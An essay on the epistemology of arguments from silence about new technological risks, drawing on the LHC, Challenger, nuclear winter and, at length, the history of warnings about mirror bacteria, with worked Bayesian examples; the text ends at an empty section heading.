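# When the silence of established disciplines is evidence about a new technological risk

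## The inference from a field's silence

People who cannot assess a technological danger for themselves usually rely on what scientists say about it, and often also on what scientists don't say. They reason that if the technology were dangerous, the relevant scientists would be saying so, and since they aren't, it is probably not dangerous. Logicians call this an argument from silence. It comes up in discussions of particle accelerators, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky gave his reasons for expecting very powerful AI this century, and guessed that readers who found them sensible would still wonder, "if this is true, why isn't it more widely discussed and accepted?"

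The person who reasons this way is an outsider, someone who must judge a danger without the training to assess it directly. A virologist, for example, is an outsider on reactor design. Reading up on the evidence is of limited help because, as the philosopher Neil Levy points out in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (2026), a layperson who cannot tell good objections from bad ones cannot judge the replies either. So outsiders watch the experts instead, and take note when the experts seem unworried.

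Here, a field is silent about an alleged danger when its researchers have published nothing that warns of it, disputes it or assesses it.

### The four links

Written out in full, the outsider's argument has more steps than its everyday form suggests.

1. Attention: if the technology were dangerous, some of the relevant scientists would have looked into the question.
2. Detection: if they had looked, they would have seen the danger.
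3. Speech: if they had seen it, they would have said so in public.
4. Transmission: if they had said so in public, the outsider would have heard by now.
5. The outsider has heard nothing.
6. So the technology is probably not dangerous.

Steps 1 to 4 describe how news of a danger would reach an outsider. The conclusion depends on all four, so an outsider who hears nothing cannot tell from the silence alone whether there was no danger or one of the steps failed. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in an opinion piece for the Illinois Times, calls the everyday version of this inference the "no news shortcut" and lists assumptions behind it that largely overlap with these steps. The shortcut is often safe. For example, anyone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can assume that it is standing.

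The attention link is weaker for the local prison, another of Goldberg's examples. A resident who has read nothing bad about the prison may conclude that it is well run, even though no reporter from the local paper ever goes there. Outsiders also misjudge this link by picking the wrong experts. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) gives the analogy that someone can know everything about cement without knowing where to put a building's emergency exits. The cement specialist's silence about the exits is therefore no reason to feel safer.

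Competent people can look for a flaw and still miss it. Eric Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes a 2007 test at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, in which a magnet unit exploded. Its designers had overlooked what the director of the laboratory that built the unit called a "very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed the problem.

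The speech link fails when an estate agent knows that the cellar floods and keeps quiet. It can also fail when people speak up, but only to their superiors. Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) retells the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets, had predicted a catastrophe in a memo to their managers six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the dispute stayed inside the two organisations until after the disaster.

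Transmission fails most easily when people outside the field have little interest in a finding. Levy imagines a video that dates the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini some nine centuries earlier than the accepted date. A viewer could not dismiss the claim by arguing that a change in scientific opinion would have made the news, because it probably would not have. Outsiders can do more to repair this link than the other three, by searching the literature, but a search will not find research that nobody did or a warning that never left the organization where it was raised.

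Levy defends an argument similar to the outsider's, that if an objection to established science were good, experts would have dealt with it by now. This assumes that experts take up the objections worth taking up, that they change their minds when an objection is good enough, and that the public hears when they do. Levy argues that anyone entitled to regard the experts as reliable is also entitled to the first two assumptions. That seems right for climate science, where many people have worked on the disputed question for decades. It helps less with a new technology, where the outsider does not yet know whether anyone is an expert on the danger. Even an excellent record of making the technology work does not show that its developers are good at finding out what harm it could do.

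### What silence is not

Open rejection is easy to mistake for silence, since neither produces a warning. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told their readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to present harms. Because the editors stated a position, an outsider can ask who holds it and on what grounds. Price did ask, and concluded that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the concern as confidently as they did.

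An outsider may also hear no clear message from a field because its researchers are still arguing. Researchers have published a great deal about what a nuclear war would do to the climate, but they disagree (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate? Scientists Are Divided*).

A published finding of no danger is much more useful to an outsider than silence, because other specialists can check it. Before the LHC started up, some people feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that the Earth has survived more than 3 × 10²² cosmic-ray strikes at least as energetic as the LHC's collisions, equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. But anything a cosmic ray produces flies off at great speed, whereas a black hole from the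 LHC might be slow enough to stay. They therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop a fast black hole. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed the reassurance in a paper, and the LHC physicists replied to some of his points.

Reassurance given only in private leaves outsiders no reasoning to check. In the 1970s, physicists at Berkeley were smashing atomic nuclei together in an accelerator called the Bevalac. Two theorists, Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick, had suggested that nuclear matter might settle into a new, more stable form if squeezed hard enough, and at a conference in 1974 someone asked what would happen if this matter could grow. Joseph Kapusta, a graduate student at Berkeley at the time, describes what followed in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). A committee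 of seven met behind closed doors for a day and a half in January 1978 and agreed unanimously that the Bevalac would not produce such matter. Few physicists ever saw the committee's one-page position paper, and when Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff could find no record of it. Two decades after the meeting, when similar fears arose about a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, that laboratory's director appointed a committee that published its reasoning in a leading physics journal.

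The public could not distinguish the Berkeley committee's all-clear from the Thiokol engineers' alarm, because in both cases the experts had formed a view that the public had not heard.

### Before and after an examination

A field may be silent about a risk because nobody has studied it, or because specialists studied it, were satisfied and moved on. Physicists no longer discuss whether the Bevalac could have destroyed the Earth, and their silence is some evidence that it could not have, because somebody once worked through the arguments. A field that never took up the question may be just as quiet, but its silence is not evidence of safety.

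A practical way to tell whether a field is silent because it has already considered and dismissed a worry is to look for a written record of the dismissal, such as an old review, a committee report or a paragraph in a textbook. Finding one settles the question, but failing to find one settles less because records can be lost, as the page from Berkeley was.

An examination can also go out of date. Johnson recounts that in 1999, after the press had taken up fears about Brookhaven, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. Media interest died down. In 2001 two separate teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could make them. CERN reexamined the question and found other grounds for calling the machine safe. The conclusion therefore survived, but an outsider reassured by the silence in 2000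 was relying on an argument that no longer held about a year later.

### Whose question is it?

Whether anyone has studied a question depends a good deal on whether it was anyone's job to study it. A question's home discipline is a field whose members think the question is theirs to answer. Some of them are paid to study it, their methods suit it, and their journals publish the results. This list is shorter and more practical than the six marks of a discipline in Armin Krishnan's *What Are Academic Disciplines?* (2009): an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge, theories to organise it, a technical language, methods, and an institutional presence through taught subjects, departments and professional associations. Krishnan thinks the institutional mark may matter most, since a field without it cannot train its next generation.

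A question can involve many disciplines without belonging to any one of them. Karnofsky asks when AI might transform the world, which draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics, history and the philosophy of probability. He notes that no job or credential makes anyone an expert on this question.

Scholars disagree about how common such gaps are. In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell drew the academic disciplines as tight clusters with empty space between them. He argued that ambitious scholars work on whatever their discipline ranks as central and neglect topics at the edges. Jacobs (2021), in *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, objects that Campbell never named the neglected topics, and that fields more often overlap. Psychologists, sociologists, economists and political scientists have all taken up the study of education, drawn by its importance and sometimes by the research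 money. The objection is sound for problems that everybody already recognises, but a danger that nobody has noticed has no prestige or money attached to it yet, so the incentives Jacobs describes cannot draw researchers to it.

Until the early 1980s, for example, assessments of nuclear war left out what smoke might do to the atmosphere, according to the National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*. Several well-funded fields had studied related questions. Weapons specialists knew that nuclear explosions start enormous fires, but they planned around blast, which was certain to occur, and thought of fire as a cause of local destruction. Atmospheric scientists studied the dust that the explosions would throw up and, from 1973, the damage to the ozone layer. People had also known for decades that smoke from great forest fires could dim the sun thousands of miles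 downwind, as the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022) recounts. A few scientists, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich, had speculated in print about what smoke from a nuclear war might do to the atmosphere, but they didn't start a research programme.

The importance of smoke was recognized partly by chance. The chemist Paul Crutzen had been in Brazil collecting smoke from burning forests for a different purpose. When he read a 1975 National Academy of Sciences report on nuclear war, he saw that it concentrated on dust and did not fully account for smoke. In 1982 he and John Birks published the first quantitative evidence that smoke could block enough sunlight to matter. Another group, which had just calculated how dust from an asteroid impact might have killed the dinosaurs, took up the problem and in 1983 announced the possibility of a "nuclear winter".

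By then nuclear weapons had existed for nearly four decades. How severe the cooling would be is still uncertain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists large unknowns at every step, from how much soot a burning city gives off to how high the smoke would rise. But the earlier silence was not evidence either way about the cooling. An outsider in 1970 who inferred from physicists' silence that smoke was not a problem would have wrongly assumed that they had studied it.

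### Why new technologies make it harder

Accidents reveal many of the risks of an old technology. Price observes that pilots and surgeons have checklists because earlier failures showed what to put on them, and that novel risks do not allow this kind of learning. Estimates of novel risks therefore depend on judgement, which varies. After the *Challenger* disaster, when the shuttle had already flown two dozen times, NASA's managers told the investigating commission that their target was no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

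Sometimes the new machine is supposed to supply the knowledge needed to assess its danger. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on Hawking radiation, which should make tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Most physicists believe in it, but nobody had observed it, and Johnson points out that the LHC was itself a possible way to test for it.

A field's experts may also have an interest in the work they are asked to judge. CERN says that half of the world's particle physicists come there to do their research, and four of the five people who wrote the 2008 safety review worked in its theory division. The American judge Richard Posner made the same complaint about the Brookhaven committee, whose members he thought had strong reasons to want the experiments to go ahead. Kapusta answers that, as far as he knew, the members had not worked together before, and that physicists enjoy finding fault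 with one another's calculations. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of sloppiness, but it is a weaker answer to Posner, because rivals within a field can all want the same experiments to go ahead.

Karnofsky compares asking AI researchers when transformative AI will arrive to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, because both groups have part of the picture but forecasting is a different activity from building. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes more than 90 per cent of notable AI models to industry and finds that developers disclose least about the most capable ones. Academics who say nothing about the dangers of these models may never have had the access needed to look for them.

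## When silence counts as evidence: coverage and probability

An outsider who finds a field silent about a risk still has to decide how much evidence that silence provides. Philosophers have described the conditions under which a person can learn from not having heard about something. Probability theory shows how much to change an estimate of the risk when those conditions are only partly met.

### Hearing about it by now

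Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in a 2010 book, *Relying on Others*, and a 2011 essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. Machuca's (2012) review of the book explains that the person infers that a claim is false from two premises: they would have heard by now if it were true, and they have no memory of hearing it. The first premise is true when the person has what Goldberg calls epistemic coverage, meaning sources reliable enough that news of this kind would have reached them.

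*Spreading the Credit* (Palermos, 2015) quotes the five conditions that Goldberg thinks are jointly sufficient for such a belief to count as knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a person knows that the footballer Lionel Messi has not signed for Real Madrid, because last night's sports news didn't mention it. The conditions apply to that case as follows.

1. Source existence: some group in the community makes a habit of reporting on such matters. Sports journalists do.
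2. Reliable coverage: the group is good at finding out the truth about these matters and at publicising it.
3. Sufficient interval: the group has had time to find out. If Messi signed an hour ago, last night's news is no help.
4. Silence: the fan has not in fact come across a report.
5. Receptivity: the fan would have come across a report if there had been one. A fan who spent the week camping without a phone fails this condition.

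The first two conditions cover attention, detection and speech, and the fifth covers the outsider's end of transmission. The sufficient interval matches none of the four links, but it matters a great deal for a new technology. Atmospheric scientists did not work out what smoke from a nuclear war might do until nearly four decades after the first bombs.

Goldberg also wanted to show that knowledge of this kind is partly social. He argues that two mentally identical people can differ in how reliable their beliefs are, because only one of them is surrounded by institutions that report well on the subject. Palermos replies that, on Goldberg's own account, reliability comes from the individual's skill at matching expectations to the institutions. If both people are reliable, they must expect different things of their communities, so they are not mentally identical. Palermos would still give the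 community a share of the credit, but because its members intend to supply the reports that people count on.

The two philosophers agree that the inference from silence depends on a correct idea of what one's sources cover, and for an outsider this agreement matters more than their dispute. Most people know roughly what sports journalists cover, but few could say whether it is anyone's job in microbiology to think about a particular hazard.

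People can easily misjudge what even ordinary news covers. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes a progressive friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen over the past two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had paid little attention. Goldberg links the mistake to what the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla call "partisan coverage filtering", in which people's preferred outlets report selectively and the gaps strengthen their existing beliefs. For instance, a loyal Fox News viewer may dismiss sound climate reports because Fox has not carried them.

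Philosophers use the term epistemic bubble for a set of sources that leaves out relevant voices. Sheeks (2022) notes in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* that a number of philosophers have recently denied that bubbles are bad in themselves, a view Sheeks calls a myth in the paper's title. Whether or not those philosophers are right, bubbles are bad for arguments from silence. Someone in a bubble may follow every report from their chosen sources and still lack coverage, and nothing in those reports will reveal the gap. When the missing news arrives from elsewhere, they can reject it because they had not heard it before.

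### Evidence, spread and closure

Goldberg wrote about people who investigate and report. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, require only that a source track whether a claim is true and make the relevant evidence available, which both eyesight and a newspaper can do. They combine Goldberg's first three conditions into one. They describe a source as having good coverage when, for a high proportion of claims, a person relying on it has evidence for the claim if and only if the claim is true.

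Suppose the rule covers both a claim and its denial, and a person has no evidence for the claim. If the claim were true, the person would have evidence for it, so the claim is false. Its denial is therefore true, and by the same rule the person has evidence for the denial. Under good coverage, then, a lack of adequate evidence for a danger is itself adequate evidence against it. Pedersen and Kallestrup know that the slogan "absence of evidence is evidence of absence" has a bad reputation, but they defend it for these cases.

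Real sources break the rule both by providing evidence for false claims and by lacking evidence for true ones. *Der Spiegel* put an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, when he was still alive, so its readers briefly had evidence for something false. An argument from silence assumes that a true claim produces evidence people can find, and that assumption fails when nobody has looked.

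The philosopher Axel Gelfert adds a requirement, which he calls epistemic penetration, that evidence must spread beyond the source that first picks it up. Pedersen and Kallestrup illustrate it with a news agency that relies on field reporters and supplies national agencies, so the final reader depends on the news being passed on at every step. They agree with Gelfert, and think their own coverage condition already implies his. The requirement is still worth stating separately for technological risks, where a finding may have to pass from a company to a journal, and then to other disciplines and the press. For example, the Thiokol engineers' memo about the shuttle's seals reached their managers but went no further.

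Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, connects coverage with older work on the argument from ignorance, which takes the lack of proof on one side as support for the other. Walton, in *Arguments from ignorance*, defends many everyday uses of this argument and condemns others. His cases include the Salem witchcraft trials and the McCarthy hearings. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, retells one of Walton's respectable examples, in which the FBI searches extensively for evidence that a certain Mr X is a communist and finds none. It is then reasonable to conclude that he probably isn't one. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, finds Walton's elaboration of this form of argument neither necessary nor useful, but the example doesn't depend on that elaboration.

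Walton holds that people may close a question once the argument over it has gone far enough. Hundleby treats coverage as the extreme case, because someone who says "I would have heard" closes the question with hardly any argument. She thinks this can justify dismissing a surprising claim, but only if somebody else has done the arguing or the searching, as the FBI did. The conclusion also remains a presumption, and new evidence can reopen the question. Treating it as the settled result of an inquiry is a fallacy that the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst named "absolutizing the failure of defense".

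Historians, who argue from silence when a document doesn't mention an event, have stricter conditions. Duncan reproduces three requirements that John Lange drew in 1966 from manuals of historical method. The document must survive and not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked.

The third requirement resembles the detection link, but the second goes beyond anything in Goldberg. Duncan's main example shows why historians want this second requirement. Paul's letters in the New Testament contain no parables, no miracles and no account of Jesus's birth, and some readers infer that Paul had never heard of them. But he could have known a good deal about Jesus's life without putting it in his letters. Most scientific literature is similarly selective. A journal of synthetic chemistry isn't meant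 to list everything that could go wrong with a compound, although a register of a drug's side effects is meant to be complete.

Even a source whose job is to give warning can fail to give it. Sherlock Holmes inferred from a guard dog's silence that the dog knew the thief who took a racehorse. Duncan points out that the dog might have been asleep, or drugged as the stable boy was, and that Holmes never checked. Lange concluded that arguments from silence are only ever suggestive and that each needs judging on its own. He hoped that a "historian and some probability logician" would draw up guidelines for weighing them.

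### How far the estimate should fall

The logician's part can begin with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, state it in terms of odds. Applied to a silent field, it reads:

odds of danger after the silence = odds of danger before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the silence if the danger is real, divided by its probability if it isn't real. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the silence counts against the danger. Bertrand Russell imagined a teapot orbiting the Sun, too small to see from Earth. The lack of sightings has a ratio of exactly 1, because nobody would have seen the teapot even if it existed.

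Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, use the same framework to show that, under certain conditions, the lack of an argument for a claim is a good argument against it. In one of their examples, someone concludes that leaving a fan on overnight isn't dangerous because there is no good reason to think it is. That inference is easy to accept because people have left fans on for generations and would have noticed if this caused fires, but a new technology has no such history.

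The four links supply the top half of the ratio. A field announces a real danger to the outsider only if every link holds, so the chance of an announcement is a product:

chance of an alarm if the danger is real = attention × detection × speech × transmission

Each figure is the chance that the link holds, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance of silence is 1 minus the product of these figures. For the bottom half, the outsider subtracts from 1 the chance that the field would raise a false alarm about a harmless technology. We count the absence of a warning as silence, assuming for now that researchers who look and find nothing wrong do not write it up.

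Suppose the outsider starts with a 10 per cent estimate that the technology is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9, and puts the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. In a mature field with the question on its agenda, the four links might have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95. Their product is 0.73, so the chance of silence is 27 per cent if the danger is real and 95 per cent if it is not. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these chances, about 0.28, lowers the estimate from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

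If attention falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the researchers are as skilled and as honest as before, but probably none of them has looked. Silence then has a 92 per cent chance even if the danger is real, so the ratio is 0.97 and the estimate falls only to 9.7 per cent. A field that isn't looking should also raise fewer false alarms, but reducing the chance of a false alarm in proportion lowers the estimate only slightly further, to 9.3 per cent. Cutting detection or speech to 0.1 instead has nearly the same effect, because the product of the three can never exceed the smallest of them.

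| Situation | Chance of silence if the danger is real | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after silence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature field with the question on its agenda | 27% | 0.28 | 3.0% |
| The same field with attention at 0.1 | 92% | 0.97 | 9.7% |
| All four links at 0.7 | 76% | 0.80 | 8.2% |
| Mature field after 5 years, attention at 0.41 | 68% | 0.72 | 7.4% |
| Mature field after 20 years, attention at 0.88 | 32% | 0.34 | 3.7% |

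In the row with all four links at 0.7, the field has no glaring fault. Researchers probably look, would probably see the danger, and would probably speak, and the outsider would probably hear them. But the chance that all four happen is only 24 per cent, so silence is weak evidence that there is no danger.

The last two rows quantify Goldberg's sufficient interval, using a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody in the field takes up the question. The estimate then falls to 7.4 per cent after five years of silence and to 3.7 per cent after twenty. If the yearly chance is zero because the question is nobody's job, even a century of silence leaves the estimate unchanged.

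Duncan objects that Bayes' theorem needs numerical inputs, which nobody has for most silences. The figures above are indeed invented, but they can show which guesses matter. Raising the false-alarm chance from 5 to 20 per cent moves the mature field's result only from 3 to 3.6 per cent, whereas lowering attention takes it most of the way back to 10 per cent. An outsider with limited time should therefore use it to find out whether anyone has looked.

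Often the outsider will still not know whether the field is attentive or inattentive. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should average their chances of silence, 27 and 92 per cent, which gives about 60. The ratio is then 0.63, and the estimate falls to about 6.5 per cent. The result also depends on the starting estimate. For a person who began at 50 per cent, even the attentive field's silence leaves a 22 per cent chance of danger.

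### Several silent fields

When a danger touches several disciplines and all of them are silent, their ratios can be multiplied only if the silences are independent of one another. For three disciplines, each as attentive as the mature field above, multiplying gives 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.022, which would lower the estimate from 10 per cent to about 0.24 per cent.

The multiplication is valid only if the fields are silent independently of one another. Secular Frontier's *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* (2012), which examines an argument against the story of Jesus's empty tomb, gives the general rule for weighing the silence of several authors. The second author's silence is evidence to the extent that, given the first author's silence, it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. The third author's silence must be weighed in the same way, given the silence of the first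 two.

At the extreme, a single cause silences all three fields, so if the first is silent, the other two are certain to be. Their silence then has a ratio of 1, and the estimate stays at 3 per cent. In a milder case, there is a one in five chance that something, such as a shared funder with no programme for the question, silences all three whether or not the risk is real. Otherwise each field speaks or stays silent independently, with the probabilities adjusted so that any single field is silent as often as before. Three silences then bring the estimate to about 2.5 per cent, ten times the figure for independent fields.

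The gap is so large because three independent fields have only about a 2 per cent chance of all missing a real danger, whereas the chance of a shared blind spot is one in five, about ten times higher. Before counting a second discipline's silence as further evidence, an outsider therefore needs some reason to think that its researchers would have spoken up even if the first discipline's had not. Separate funding or a separate tradition of testing for hazards would be such a reason.

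### Who gains by speaking

Whether people who know about a danger mention it depends on what they stand to gain or lose by doing so. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed on Econlib (2006) that silence is informative when people who know the answer usually benefit from speaking up and people who don't know it usually benefit from keeping quiet. Examiners rely on this when they take a blank answer as a sign of ignorance. But leaving Tolstoy out of a mathematics exam doesn't suggest that a student has never heard of him, because mentioning him would take time and earn no marks.

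Research has both kinds of silence. A toxicologist who finds that a common chemical is poisonous can expect a publication and some attention, so toxicologists' silence about a chemical they test is informative. A chemist who has a passing worry about the same chemical while writing a paper on how to make it is more like the student with Tolstoy. Where people could be punished for breaking secrecy rules or displeasing an employer, those who know of a risk are better off staying silent, and Caplan's condition fails outright.

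Caplan then argued that a defendant who declines to testify is probably guilty. Several readers objected that lawyers often advise innocent clients not to testify, because a nervous witness can do badly under cross-examination. The objection is a good one by Caplan's own test, because silence is only weak evidence of guilt if innocent defendants also gain from it.

Young and colleagues studied how people weigh silence when the speaker has something to gain. Earlier experiments by Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) had supported a Bayesian account of how people judge arguments from ignorance, and Young and colleagues added a model of the speaker's motives. In this model, a speaker who badly wants others to believe something will assert it if they think it true. If they think it false, they will lie when the consequences of lying are minor and say nothing when the consequences are serious.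 A speaker who knows nothing about the matter has no belief to report. To a listener, silence from someone who would have liked to say yes therefore suggests that the answer is no.

In the first study, 325 British participants read eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of a tax reform. The dialogues varied in three ways: the politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament; the question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street; and it asked either whether the reform had improved the nation's wealth or whether it had worsened its debt. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, what a listener should believe about the reform. A separate group of 49 people estimated how biased, expert and constrained each politician would be, and the researchers used those estimates in the model.

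As the model predicted, participants took silence as a sign that the politician could not honestly give the welcome answer, and they inferred this more strongly for the minister and for questions in parliament. The model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between the eight average ratings, but these averages do not show how widely individuals differed.

The second study went less well. Its 185 participants judged whether a man called Carl had misbehaved at work, after his colleague Keith said nothing when asked about it. A programming error ejected some people at random, leaving 939 ratings out of an expected 1,696. When Keith was Carl's friend, his silence made participants more inclined to think Carl guilty, as the model predicted. When Keith was Carl's enemy, his silence made them less inclined to think so, but this effect was stronger when Keith rarely saw Carl at work and when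 the question came up at a party. The model predicted a weaker effect in both cases. Young and colleagues suspect that participants allowed for loyalty among colleagues, but they could not reproduce the results by adding loyalty to the model.

People seem to be fairly good at interpreting a person's refusal to answer. But in both studies, someone had asked the question directly and the listener knew it, so neither attention nor transmission was in doubt. Most silent fields have never faced the question, so an outsider who interprets their silence as one would a politician's is making a usually sound inference where its conditions aren't met.

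The usual inference from silence to safety can reverse when people are asked directly about a risk and have a motive to deny it. If a company's engineers would very much like to call their product safe, but say nothing when a parliamentary committee asks whether it is, their silence is a reason to raise the estimate of danger.

### The missing rebuttal

People who believe a warning sometimes argue from silence too, claiming that it must have some merit because no expert has refuted it. A reader of Caplan's post used this argument against Caplan himself, concluding that he couldn't answer a well-known online critique of capitalism because he never had. Another reader replied that Caplan was busy with his classes and research.

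The arithmetic of the earlier example also applies in reverse, to a missing rebuttal. Suppose that an attentive field has a 73 per cent chance of publishing a rebuttal that reaches the outsider if the warning is false, and a 5 per cent chance of publishing a mistaken one if the warning is true. A missing rebuttal then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 in favour of the danger, which raises the estimated probability that the warning is true from 10 to 28 per cent. With attention at 0.1, the ratio is 1.03 and the estimate rises only to 10.3 per cent. If nobody in the field is looking, neither a missing rebuttal nor a missing alarm is useful evidence about the risk.

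When a warning comes from outside a field, the field's own researchers have usually neither confirmed nor answered it, so an outsider who hears it faces both absences at once. The mature field's fall to 3 per cent depended on the assumption that researchers who look and find nothing wrong do not publish. That is plausible before anyone has raised the question, but once a warning is circulating, a researcher who has checked it and found it mistaken has good reason to publish that finding.

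If the attentive field would publish a rebuttal as readily as a warning, it has a 22 per cent chance of publishing neither, whether or not the danger is real. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and complete silence leaves the estimate at 10 per cent. The field with attention at 0.1 has an 87 per cent chance of publishing neither. Complete silence after a public warning is therefore about four times as likely from the field that has hardly looked as from the one that has.

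## A danger that belonged to no field: mirror bacteria

In 1992 two chemists warned that mirror bacteria, a kind of artificial organism that nobody has made, would be immune to attack by ordinary life if they ever escaped from a laboratory. For about thirty years biologists neither confirmed nor refuted the warning. This history is a good test of the attention link because the scientists involved have since described who had looked into the danger and who had not.

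### Left-handed and right-handed life

A left hand and a right hand have the same parts in the same order, but neither can be turned to fit exactly over the other. Chemists call anything with this property chiral, from the Greek word for hand. Many of the molecules in living things are chiral and could exist in either form, but all known life builds DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every chiral molecule. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium would have to be made in a laboratory.

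A mirror bacterium would function like an ordinary one on its own, but the worry is how other organisms would respond to it. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Macrophages, white blood cells that are among the first to respond to an infection, have receptors that bind to particular molecules on bacteria, and these receptors may not bind to the mirror-image versions. Antibody production could fail too. To make antibodies, the body normally cuts up an invader's proteins and presents the pieces to other immune cells, but the enzymes that cut them work poorly on mirror proteins.

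*The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse, 2024) describes some of the evidence for this. Mice injected with mirror proteins made no detectable antibodies, although they did make them against the ordinary versions. People with a rare inherited defect in the molecules that present pieces of proteins to immune cells have constant infections and are unlikely to live past ten. The second finding is indirect evidence, since these people are ill with ordinary bacteria. It shows how badly the body copes without this part of its defences, but not whether a mirror bacterium would get past it.

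Outside the body, predators limit bacterial populations. The most numerous of these predators are phages, viruses that infect bacteria and also depend on matching shapes. In *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (Harvard Magazine, 2025), Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-chaired the group behind the 2024 paper, said he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist normal phages. If neither immune systems nor predators stopped it, an escaped mirror bacterium might infect an unusually wide range of plants and animals and persist in soil and water between infections.

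### Two warnings and a workshop

The 1992 warning was a response to an experiment at the Scripps Research Institute in California. Three biologists there had made an HIV enzyme in both its natural and mirror forms, and found that each form cut only target molecules of the matching handedness. James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, chemists at Purdue University, replied that escaped mirror organisms "would have a built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". They advised anyone who hoped to make such organisms to think about this in detail before starting. In 2010, an article in Wired said that a photosynthetic mirror microbe might wipe out life as we know it.

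The science writer Stephen Ornes (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, published in MIT Technology Review in April. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and infectious disease specialist, told Ornes that synthetic biologists did not seriously consider the threat at the time. Chemists had made a single mirror protein, and a whole microbe seemed so remote that the argument was almost entirely theoretical. It was reasonable to give the threat low priority, since nobody can follow up every hazard of things that may never exist. But no one was responsible for returning to the question as the chemistry advanced.

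In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in northern Virginia to think up ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government agency that funds basic research. One of their favourite ideas was to make mirror bacteria. This would be extremely hard, but scientists might learn how cells work or how life began, and mirror microbes might one day manufacture drugs. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who attended, recalls that everybody "thought this was cool".

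The NSF went on to award grants totaling around $4 million, according to *The Doomsday Organism* (Zadeh, 2026). The recipients included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who was later first author of the 2024 paper. Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology research.

"There was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room," Glass told Ornes. He thought he came closest, because he works with bacteria that cause disease, but he does not study how they infect their hosts. He said nobody there had thought to examine the concerns about immunity that others had already raised.

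### Who knew what

Most of the knowledge needed to see the danger existed by 2019, but it was spread across several fields. Chemists knew how large their mirror molecules were becoming. According to Glass, they did not know how close synthetic biologists were to building an ordinary cell from non-living parts, and synthetic biologists had not noticed the chemists' progress. Each group knew about only half of the relevant work, so each could reasonably think a mirror organism was a very long way off.

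Immunologists knew how much the body's defences depend on the shape of molecules, and ecologists knew what happens to a species that has lost its predators. Neither group had any reason to apply this knowledge to a bacterium that did not exist and that nobody had asked them about.

The people who made mirror molecules hoped to use them as drugs because they already knew that the body's enzymes cannot easily break such molecules down and that the immune system tends to ignore them. Zadeh points out that the same qualities would make a mirror organism dangerous. These qualities are an advantage in a drug because a drug does not multiply. A chemist could therefore work with them for years, and mention them in every grant application, without seeing them as a warning.

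Even the right specialist could miss the problem at first. When Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, heard about mirror life in 2024, his reaction was "Who cares if it's a mirror?", because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. When he looked more closely, he saw that the receptors that first detect a bacterium are themselves chiral, so the body might never start making antibodies. Hand later signed the 2024 paper. His first reaction suggests that an immunologist at the workshop in Virginia might have kept attention on the question but still missed the danger.

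### The search for a mistake

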